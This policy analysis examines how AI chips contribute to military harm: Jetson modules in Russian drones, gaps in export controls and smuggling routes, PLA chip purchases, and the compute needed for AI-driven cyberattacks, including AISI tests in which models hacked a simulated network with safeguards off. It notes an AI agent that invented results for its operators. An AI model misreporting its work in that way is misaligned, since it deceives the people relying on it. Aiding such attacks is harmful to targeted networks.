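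The Shahed is a much larger, Iranian-designed drone. Ukrainian forces shot down a modified one in June 2025. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), an entry in a Ukrainian intelligence database, identifies the drone's computer as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit. Nvidia advertises a later version of that kit to students in *Back to School*.

Least is known about the S-71M, a missile with a 250-kilogram warhead that a fighter jet can launch from up to 300 kilometres away. Ukrainian intelligence said only that the missile's module "may indicate" the use of AI, according to Levytska in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*. Analysts cited by HotHardware think the module processes images from a Chinese-made camera and adjusts the missile's course just before impact.

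### What the computer adds to a drone

An ordinary attack drone sends video to a pilot, who sends back steering commands. If the enemy jams either signal with radio noise, the pilot loses control. Drones that fly to preset coordinates don't need a pilot, but they can miss if the enemy jams satellite navigation, and they cannot follow a moving target.

Onboard inference removes a drone's need for a link to its pilot in two stages. In the simpler version, which the Russian and Ukrainian armies already used widely, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the computer locks onto its image, so the drone can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the connection. The pilot still needs a working link until the target is in view, and the Institute for the Study of War notes that Russia made this difficult for Ukrainian drones by jamming along the front line rather than near the target.

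In the fuller version, the computer also does the pilot's work earlier in the flight. It navigates by matching the ground below to stored images, searches the camera picture for anything that resembles its training examples, and steers towards the best match. An army can then launch more drones than it has pilots, and its pilots, who have become prime targets, are less exposed.

The drone's computer has to find the target quickly. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in 2025 that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. A drone flying at the V2U's cruising speed of 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 30 seconds, so the computer would have less time than that to find the target and turn the drone towards it. It cannot wait for a reply from a distant data centre, and jamming would block the reply.

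Most of what makes the drone a weapon comes from its other parts. The airframe, motor and battery carry it to the target, the camera supplies the picture, and the explosive does the killing. For example, the modified Shahed had an engine and warhead much like those of earlier versions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *New Shahed drone with AI thermal targeting discovered in Ukraine* (2025). The new computer changed what the drone could find but had little effect on the damage it could do.

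The software determines what counts as a target. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the fatal Molniya as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Such training takes thousands of images rather than the enormous body of text used to train a chatbot, and a programmer can probably do it on a good home graphics card. When Nvidia introduced the Orin range, it said it also supplies ready-made models that recognise people and vehicles, and tools that generate artificial training images. There is no public evidence that the Molniya's programmers used these models or tools.

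Getting the software to work reliably in combat seems harder than getting the chip. The head of a Ukrainian drone company blamed weak guidance algorithms for slow progress in 2024, and another manufacturer called the technology "raw" a year later. If software is the limiting factor, a shortage of modules would hold these weapons back less than their price and small size might suggest.

The International Red Cross opposes AI weapons that select targets without a human involved, partly because they may fail to tell civilians from soldiers. Some experts reply that a weapon that can recognize targets is safer than an artillery shell, which hits whatever is there. The Zaporizhzhia strike complicates both arguments because better software might have helped the weapon avoid the wall, but the weapon would then have flown into the propane tanks of a civilian petrol station that people had chosen to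 attack.

### How direct is the threat?

A Jetson module inside an armed drone scores very high on closeness, the test of how few human decisions remain between an object and the harm. One decision remains before launch and none after. That makes it closer to harm than a loaded rifle, which someone must fire with the target in view. The same module on a shop shelf scores low, because the buyer would have to build or buy a drone, fit a warhead, write the software and choose where to send it.

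The Zaporizhzhia case is consistent with the premise that harm requires a person who decides on it. People deliberately sent an armed drone to a petrol station and left only the final choice to the computer.

Uplift is probably moderate. The best substitute is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which lets a pilot see and steer without radio, so jamming does not affect it. Both armies turned to these drones in 2024 and 2025, while onboard vision was still failing too often. The Institute for the Study of War credits these simple drones with precise strikes on armoured equipment. But the cable limits the drone's range, and the drone still needs a pilot. The module therefore helps most on long flights and in large waves of drones, which is how Russia was using the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia.

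The module is easy to replace. Russia needs one per drone, and each costs a few hundred dollars. In May 2025, Russia reportedly flew 30 to 50 of these drones a day, a rate that would use up about 11,000 to 18,000 modules a year. These would cost about $7 million to $11 million at $599 each, Nvidia's original bulk price for the 16-gigabyte Orin NX. Smugglers got an estimated $17 million of Nvidia hardware into Russia in 2023, according to TechSpot, a technology news site. That figure covers all kinds of products, and smugglers charge a markup, but it suggests that supply on this scale is possible.

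Russia would struggle more if it lost every foreign supplier at once. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia still cannot fully replace imported high-tech components with its own. But other companies besides Nvidia make small AI computers. The Lancet-3 used a Jetson TX2, which Nvidia launched in 2017, so a rival's module could be several years behind the Orin and still be good enough for some of this work.

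Only a small share of Jetson use is harmful, because most buyers build robots, cameras and student projects. But nearly all the modules that a Russian drone factory buys go into weapons or weapons testing. Nvidia's description of its customers is therefore fair overall, but it is of little use in assessing a buyer like that factory.

### Far below the export thresholds

US chip rules do not cover these modules, because they are too slow. The rules use a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its numbers. The Orin NX has a TPP of 400, or 624 with Nvidia's later software. The 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security controls chips that are not meant for data centres only if their TPP is at least 4,800. The lowest threshold for data-centre chips is 1,600, and it applies only to chips with high performance for their area.

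The fastest Orin module, the 64-gigabyte AGX Orin, is below all of these figures, with 138 trillion dense operations a second at 8 bits and a TPP of 1,104. Nvidia's newest module, Jetson Thor, comes much closer to them. Its advertised speed of 2,070 trillion operations a second is for sparse operations at 4 bits, so its dense speed is about 1,035 trillion and its TPP is about 4,140.

The threshold is high because the rules are meant to slow the development of large AI models, and the chips in drones aren't used to train them. As a result, the chips physically built into weapons are among those the rules don't restrict. A complete ban on selling H200s to China would not have prevented the use of a Jetson in the Molniya.

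The United States could lower the TPP threshold to 400, but the threshold would then also cover most gaming laptops. TPP is a poor way to identify drone computers because chips with the same modest speed can also sort parcels or steer a lawnmower.

### Sanctions, end-use rules and resale

HotHardware says US rules do not typically bar the sale of such low-power hardware, which is true for most countries but not for Russia. TechSpot reports that the United States has effectively banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since early 2022 and has blacklisted hundreds of Russian buyers. Washington has also sanctioned ZALA Aero, the maker of the Lancet-3. Under end-use rules, an exporter may need a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows, or has good reason to know, that a military user will get the item.

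These rules are weak because they depend on what the seller knows. A distributor who sells fifty Jetsons to a robotics firm in Hong Kong may have no reason to be suspicious. That firm can sell them to a second company, which posts them to Russia. US law still applies to American goods when a foreign company re-exports them, but American officials have to find the company first, and its owners can close it and open another. TechSpot describes smugglers relabelling chips as consumer gadgets and forwarding small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Turkey.

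A module may also arrive inside another product. The V2U's Jetson was part of a minicomputer from the Chinese company Leetop, so Russia could buy the American processor in a finished Chinese computer. Ukrainian authorities say about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons come through China, according to The Insider.

The S-71M shows that the ban has achieved little for this kind of part. In *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile*, Dovhaniuk reports that the missile's module left the factory in March 2025, while HotHardware dates the processor's packaging to October 2025. Either way, the module reached a Russian missile maker at least three years after the restrictions began.

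Faragasso wants manufacturers to sell critical parts directly instead of through distributors, check buyers more thoroughly, and stop sending certain parts to China. Direct sales would make suspicious patterns in large orders easier to notice, because one company would see every request. They would help much less with second-hand modules, which Nvidia says many resellers stock. Ending these shipments to China would close the main route, but it would also block many harmless sales and give Chinese manufacturers a strong reason to make a substitute that Russia could buy openly.

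Tighter checks could still raise the price and cause delays. That might matter for a Molniya, which is useful largely because it is cheap enough to lose in large numbers, but it would hardly matter for a cruise missile, whose maker could pay ten times the normal price for a $599 part without adding much to the cost of the weapon.

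## Chips as tools of military research and planning

The computers that help design a warhead or plan an operation can be far from any battlefield. The United States restricted exports of such computers long before anyone sold AI chips, partly because a fast computer can simulate a nuclear explosion.

### Supercomputers and nuclear tests

To simulate an explosion, a programmer divides the device into a grid of small cells and gives each a starting density, temperature and pressure. The computer works out how every cell affects its neighbours over a tiny fraction of a second, updates the values and repeats. GPUs suit this work because they can do the same calculation for many cells at once.

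Smaller cells give a more accurate answer, but the cost rises steeply. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions makes eight times as many of them, and the time steps usually have to be half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold:

work ∝ 1 ÷ (cell width)⁴

A computer ten times as fast can therefore make the cells only about 1.8 times narrower in the same running time.

US officials used to rate computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, says that in 1992 any export above 195 MTOPS needed a licence. The limit for military buyers in China and Russia was 2,000 in 1996, and by March 2002 the limit for any buyer there was 190,000. Officials kept raising the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. A typical new desktop in 2004 ran at 6,000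 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times what a Chinese military buyer could get without a licence eight years earlier. Buyers could also link several weaker machines, as Lewis points out in *H200*. Ordinary hardware has started to pass the current thresholds for AI chips too. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a Total Processing Performance of about 5,300, above the 4,800 threshold for chips not meant for data centres.

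Some buyers evaded the limits. After the United States refused several licences, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for its nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov. Russia agreed after two years of negotiations to move them to a commercial computing centre, also in Sarov.

In 1998 the US Department of Energy studied how far access to faster computers would help other countries' nuclear programmes. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, summarises the findings. The benefit depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the country had good data from real tests to check its simulations against. A new nuclear state could probably build only a simple bomb, for which personal computers were adequate. Russia had tested so much that it would gain relatively little. China, which had announced a halt to its own tests in 1996, stood to gain the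 most, particularly if a ban ended all testing.

The Commerce Department thought the danger was overrated. It told the auditors that computing power was a secondary consideration for many military uses, and that many of them ran well enough on computers whose export nobody could control. When the auditors asked for supporting research, the department cited one Stanford study from 1995. The Defense Department, by contrast, had listed fast computers as important for developing weapons of mass destruction.

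### China's nuclear weapons laboratory

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) is China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. The United States put it on the Entity List, its export blacklist, in 1997. Yet CAEP bought American chips from resellers in China at least a dozen times between 2020 and early 2023, as Lin and Strumpf (2023) found in *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Many of the chips went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes the modelling of nuclear explosions.

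In a November 2020 tender, CAEP sought computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips. Four of the Nvidia chips were V100s, high-end data-centre GPUs. Versions of other chips that CAEP bought were on sale to anyone on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Nvidia said that the chips in CAEP's research were general-purpose graphics chips of the kind found in home computers, and that no company can track where every PC ends up.

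Lin and Strumpf also found at least 34 CAEP papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts judged that the research in at least seven could help maintain a nuclear stockpile. Six of these concerned inertial confinement fusion, which uses powerful lasers to produce fusion reactions like those in a hydrogen bomb. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who reviewed the papers, said that countries run such experiments to refine the computer codes they use to maintain their warheads without testing them.

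This is good evidence that a weapons laboratory used American chips, but the chips probably helped only a little. China already had warheads that it had tested. One of the six fusion papers described an Intel desktop processor and a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card sold for gaming in 2017. Codes that simulate explosions normally use 64-bit numbers, which that card processes at 1/32 of its 32-bit speed. CAEP's most sensitive work presumably does not appear in journals, so it may have done more with the chips than the papers show. Still, in 2022 the Pentagon expected China to go from more than 400 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035, and that expansion depends more on plutonium and factories than on graphics cards.

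Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer with tens of thousands of Intel processors, probably contributed more. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, researchers used it for calculations related to nuclear explosions. In 2015 the US government blocked further sales to the institutions behind it. A year later China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors and was then the fastest supercomputer in the world. American chips were useful for this kind of work, but China could replace them with its own.

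### What the PLA has tried to buy

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its purchasing requests so that companies can bid. Three groups of researchers and journalists released reviews of such records in 2026.

The largest collection of chip purchases is in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It draws on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular chip. The A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 records. The A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia altered to comply with the ban, appears in 70. The newer H100 appears in 58, and its export version, the H800, in 17.

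The biggest contract was for a cluster of 474 linked servers, at about $55 million. The buyer was the National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2 and has been on the Entity List since 2015. That is about $116,000 per server, which is not enough for one with eight of the best Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, a typical price in recent Chinese university purchases, the whole sum would have bought about 1,800 restricted chips.

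Smaller orders give a better idea of what the chips are for. In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s and specified that they must run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Websites usually store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, which is hard to unscramble. Hashcat guesses a password, scrambles the guess and checks whether the result matches. A GPU can try many guesses at once. This requires no AI model, and hobbyists do it on gaming cards.

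WireScreen identified 374 companies that supplied these buyers. They ranged from large listed firms to shell companies with a single employee, and some had switched from food trading to selling GPUs. Military buyers often wanted Nvidia chips installed in servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase would look domestic.

WireScreen's title goes further than its evidence, because the records include suppliers' agreements to deliver chips but do not document the final delivery, as The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) makes clear. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. With hundreds of orders over six years, some chips very likely arrived, but the records do not show how many. Some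 orders certainly failed. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the PLA's cyber force, had to readvertise some requests in a different form after the US controls of 2022 and 2023.

### Requests for planning and targeting tools

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, covers a wider range of purchases. It is based on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger set, then read a large subset themselves.

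The PLA asked for software that would forecast political unrest from news and social media, match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and pick out underwater objects in sonar data. It also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Some of the ocean projects needed so much data that the PLA asked for extra storage and computing power.

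Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think many were for prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. The requests do not show whether any supplier produced something that worked, and classified purchases are not included.

A planning tool that works badly could also be dangerous. The PLA is interested in these tools partly because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on the tools could lead China to misread a crisis. Limiting the PLA to slower chips would not obviously reduce that danger.

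### Two channels from American chips to the PLA

In April 2026, two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, described how American chips reach these projects. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, distinguishes between chips that the PLA uses itself and civilian AI models that Chinese companies have trained on American chips.

McFaul and Bresnick's clearest example of direct use is a PLA laboratory's May 2025 request for sixteen H100s. The laboratory wanted to study "electromagnetic-characterization" and "infrared-characterization" modelling, which probably means predicting how an object looks to radar and heat sensors. That would help designers of missiles, or of aircraft that need to avoid them. In July 2025 another buyer asked for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick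 say this could be useful for modelling weapons, among many other things, so its purpose is much less certain.

The laboratory that wanted the H100s planned to use two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. The larger one has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on two H100s, so sixteen chips could run eight copies of it. Sixteen chips are plenty for running and adapting an existing model. DeepSeek-70B is probably a retrained version of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download.

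The PLA can benefit from American chips through civilian companies without owning any itself. DeepSeek trained its main models on Nvidia hardware and published the weights, so a military contractor can download the models and run them on Chinese chips. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document writing, image comparison and flight path analysis. Other buyers wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, or to work with systems for "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a practice network for hackers and defenders, that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent penetration".

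Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from about six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and found that defence companies had won contracts to build AI tools for the PLA. Some winning bidders used Huawei's AI chips as a selling point, according to the *New York Times*. The PLA can therefore avoid American hardware in its own facilities and still benefit from the American hardware that DeepSeek uses.

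How much the PLA benefits is less clear. McFaul and Bresnick argue that restrictions that slow Chinese AI companies will also slow the PLA. They are probably right about demanding work such as hacking, but a slowdown matters less for translation and document writing, which older models already do well. The PLA could also have downloaded Llama if DeepSeek had never had enough chips.

### Universities that work for the military

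Some of the buyers are universities that do military research as well as teaching. In June 2026 Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* identified at least seven seeking access to H200s. Two of them, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, are on the Entity List because of their work for the PLA, and both wanted to rent the chips rather than buy them. Records going back to 2011 show more than 25 universities and laboratories with military links using or seeking older Nvidia chips.

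Bloomberg found no sign of large orders or violations of US export controls. It could not establish whether anyone had obtained an H200 or how they would have used it. Many of the requests were for small quantities, such as one server with eight GPUs.

There is better evidence that universities have received older chips. Beihang acquired a workstation with four A100s in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip.

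A university with military links may also buy chips for civilian projects. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) includes a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. The university wanted them for a project on operating a container terminal remotely. It had not yet awarded the contract.

Together these reviews contain much stronger evidence for old chips than for new ones.

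| Review | Hardware | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Strumpf | Consumer graphics cards | Published research by people who had used them |
| C4ADS | 56 restricted Nvidia chips | Purchases by universities and institutes |
| WireScreen | A100, A800, H100, H800 | Agreements by suppliers to deliver |
| McFaul and Bresnick | H100, H20 | Requests |
| Bloomberg | H200 | Attempts to buy or rent |

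Even a confirmed delivery would not show that a chip contributed to a system in service, since an engineer could use an A100 for a year on a radar project that the PLA then cancels. No public record connects any of the data-centre chips in these reviews to a weapon or planning system that the PLA has put into service. Some may well have contributed to one, but armed forces do not announce such things.

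### Is American hardware too risky for the PLA?

Huang has argued for some time that the Chinese military does not want Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech* reports that he told CNN in July 2025 that the PLA "simply can't rely on it" because Washington could limit the supply at any time. He added that China already had plenty of its own computing capacity.

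This is wrong about what the PLA tries to buy, though partly right about what Chinese leaders want. Military buyers named American chips hundreds of times, including after the controls had shown how easily Washington could cut them off. But many of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology. A Reuters review in October 2025, which Taipei Times (2025) carried, found that PLA-affiliated organisations were seeking and using Huawei chips, although Reuters could not verify all the tenders. American companies had designed nearly all of the AI chips that researchers could identify in Chinese military contracts from 2020, so the PLA has probably diversified since then. But a preference for Chinese server brands is weak evidence of independence if the servers contain Nvidia chips.

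Huang's argument is also stronger for some uses than for others. It would be reckless to build an air defence network that stops working when an American company withholds spare parts. A weapons designer takes a much smaller risk, because if Washington bans the next generation of chips, the designer still has the old ones and the results they have produced.

### A few dozen chips, or millions to spare

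Nvidia has also argued that the quantities involved are small. John Rizzo, a company spokesman, told the *New York Times* that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it would be "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

The quantities are small by industry standards. In March 2026 US officials were considering a cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). That is more than 4,600 times the sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory wanted. But "a few dozen" is too low for the PLA as a whole, since the 474-node cluster alone was far bigger. The public records leave out secret purchases but include failed orders and orders that a buyer advertised twice, so the true total could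 be higher or lower than a simple count suggests.

A hundred thousand chips is also the wrong comparison for most of this work. It is a sensible figure for training one of the world's best models. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, says that one server with eight GPUs is enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for cyber operations or the development of autonomous weapons. A rough calculation supports him. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

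operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Retraining a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens of military documents, the equivalent of several hundred long books, would take about 4 × 10^19 operations. Eight H200 chips could do that in an hour and a half at peak speed. Real training runs are several times slower, but the job would still take a day at most.

Deng adds that the job would run significantly faster on H200s than on Chinese chips. He may be right, but a delay of a few hours would hardly put a laboratory at a military disadvantage. On paper, Huawei's 910C does 16-bit arithmetic at nearly four-fifths of the H200's speed, so the same job would take about two hours on it at peak speed. Even on Patel's lower figures for the 910C, it would take less than five hours.

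Rizzo also told The New York Times that China makes enough chips to meet every military need and still has "millions to spare". The first part of that claim is plausible. If each of the 540 requests that name a chip had been for a hundred chips, the total would be 54,000, or about 7 per cent of the Ascend chips that Huawei was expected to make in 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910C is also at least as fast as the A100, the chip that PLA buyers named most often. They may have kept asking for A100s because their engineers had already written programs for Nvidia's CUDA software, or because the 910C was hard to get when they placed the order.

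The second part is misleading, because Chinese companies want far more AI chips than Huawei can make. If the PLA takes ten thousand of Huawei's chips, companies such as Alibaba have ten thousand fewer unless they can import replacements. Exports to civilian buyers can therefore help the PLA even if every exported chip stays in a civilian data centre.

### Small military orders and large civilian ones

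A military order for a dozen H100s could lead fairly directly to harm, since the buyer may be designing missiles. But the chips add little to most of the jobs in these records, and they are easy to replace. A laboratory can use Huawei chips, wait a little longer, rent time in a commercial data centre or find a smuggler. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The controls have made such purchases slower and more expensive. Costello thinks the PLA needed about a year to adapt to them.

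Large physics simulations are a partial exception. A weapons laboratory that wants much finer detail needs thousands of fast chips rather than a dozen, and China would have to take them from its own limited production. Even then, the laboratory would gain little without test data.

Civilian orders are further removed from military use, but they are so much larger that they probably matter more. In 2025, Chinese technology companies were waiting for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. Chinese factories could not have made enough chips to replace them. At peak speed, a training run of 10^24 operations would take two years on sixteen H100s and less than four hours on 75,000 H200s. A company with that much hardware can train many models, discard the failures and publish the best one.

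Some proposals in Congress would not stop the PLA from using models that Chinese companies publish. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to certify that exported chips would not be used to help an adversary's military. A Chinese company could honestly promise not to let the military use its data centre and still publish a model, trained there, that the PLA could download.

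## Large numbers of chips and AI models capable of mass harm

A model that can break into well-defended computer networks would be a bigger worry than a published translation model, which is of modest use to a hostile army. Someone running thousands of copies of the hacking model could attack hospitals, banks and power companies across a country at the same time. Making such a model takes a great many chips, and the number needed to run it depends on how much damage the attacker wants to do.

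The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection that includes a lot of computer code. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the developer's software adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever worked. This training can produce a dangerous ability that nobody intended, because a model that can find mistakes in a program to repair them can also find them to break in. The person who misuses the model could be an official of the developer's own government, a customer who gets round the safeguards, a thief who copies the weights, or anyone if the developer has published them.

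### Thirty thousand chips for three months

The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the combined useful speed of the chips. One example is a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report most models. In real training, an H100 or H200 reaches perhaps 40 per cent of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

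| Chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,900 years |
| 16 (the H100s a PLA laboratory requested in 2025) | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 30,000 | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

Thirty thousand chips would cost $900 million at $30,000 each, roughly what Chinese universities have been paying, and would draw 21 megawatts before cooling. Adding or removing one chip would make no noticeable difference, but losing 10,000 would lengthen the run from 96 days to 145.

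Some developers use even bigger clusters. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on its largest cluster to date, with more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, which cites *Fortune*.

### What AI models could hack by December 2026

GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also have the strongest published hacking results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no planted weakness for the attacker to find, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026).

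GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

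The test favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Real defenders might have noticed and stopped the intrusion. The result better indicates what a government or a thief with unrestricted access could attempt than what an ordinary subscriber could do.

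AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model qualifies for that rating if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second criterion because it is a single simulated network.

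AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks improved quickly during 2026. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 per attempt. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended network. A model finished Zero Energy within the next eight months.

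Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had also found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard that would resist quantum computers. Computers use digital signatures to check that a message or software update comes from the stated sender. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, which reduces the work of breaking a key by far more than half, for example from 2^128 steps to 2^64.

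Finding the attack on the HAWK signature scheme took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model usage. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding the attack. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery probably prevented harm. A hostile state that found a similar flaw in a scheme already in use could keep the flaw secret and forge signatures on malicious software.

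Actual attacks have been less impressive than the tests. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to target about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but it achieved only a few break-ins and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its claims. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A rise in ordinary break-ins falls far short of mass harm, though the NCSC also said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent at lower cost.

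### A few servers are enough to attack

A single attack takes far less computing than training. AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Running a model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight and each token:

operations ≈ 2 × weights × tokens

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size of their models, but suppose one has a trillion weights and uses them all for every token. Thirty million tokens would then take 6 × 10^19 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations is about 1.7 million times as large. One chip working at the training speed above would need 42 hours for the attack. Inference usually uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does, so the attack would take longer than that on one chip, but a handful of chips could still finish it within days.

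A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, which sets a minimum number of chips. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of twenty H200 chips. Three servers with eight H200s each would hold the weights and leave enough memory to run the model. Almost any government could buy these servers, and so could a well-funded criminal group.

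Some attackers don't need their own chips. The group that Anthropic caught was using Anthropic's service, and the NCSC says attackers also rely on "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to a company's model over the internet. Refusing to export chips doesn't prevent this, but the company that runs the model can cut the user off.

Developers therefore usually need more chips to train a model of this kind than they can easily get, whereas someone using the model for a single attack is usually limited by how capable the model is. The PLA unit that wanted to use DeepSeek for "intelligent penetration" was in this position, since it could download DeepSeek's weights but could not make them better at hacking without further training.

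### What extra chips buy an attacker or a defender

An attacker who wants to hit thousands of targets needs a lot of chips. Suppose each copy of a model occupies 24 chips, as Kimi K3 would, and takes 15.4 hours to attack a network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the test. Each copy could then attack about one and a half networks a day, and an owner of 30,000 chips could run 1,250 copies and attack about 1,950 networks a day. The true number could be higher, because one set of chips can process many requests at once, or much lower, because real networks have people defending them.

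More chips also let an attacker spend more computation on each target. A model that fails with 10 million tokens may succeed with 30 million, as AISI's experience with The Last Ones suggests. The HAWK attack cost about 600 times as much as a median break-in to Zero Energy, but breaking a widely used encryption scheme would presumably be worth far more than that to an intelligence agency. Beyond some point, though, the attacker runs short of other things, such as targets worth attacking and people to read the stolen data.

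Defenders can use inference in the same way, by having models search their software for flaws before an attacker does. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI was already helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Linux runs much of the internet, so those patches could protect many organisations if they install them.

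Equal numbers of chips may not help attackers and defenders equally. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. One likely reason is that a hospital cannot let an AI agent experiment on computers its patients depend on, whereas an attacker doesn't much care if something breaks. Defenders also have to fix every serious flaw, because an attacker may need only one.

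### How quickly the number of chips falls

The figure of 30,000 chips is true only for a particular set of methods, and developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many tests of AI models on a single scale and estimates how much of the improvement came from better software rather than more compute. According to the research group Epoch AI, the result is that the training compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

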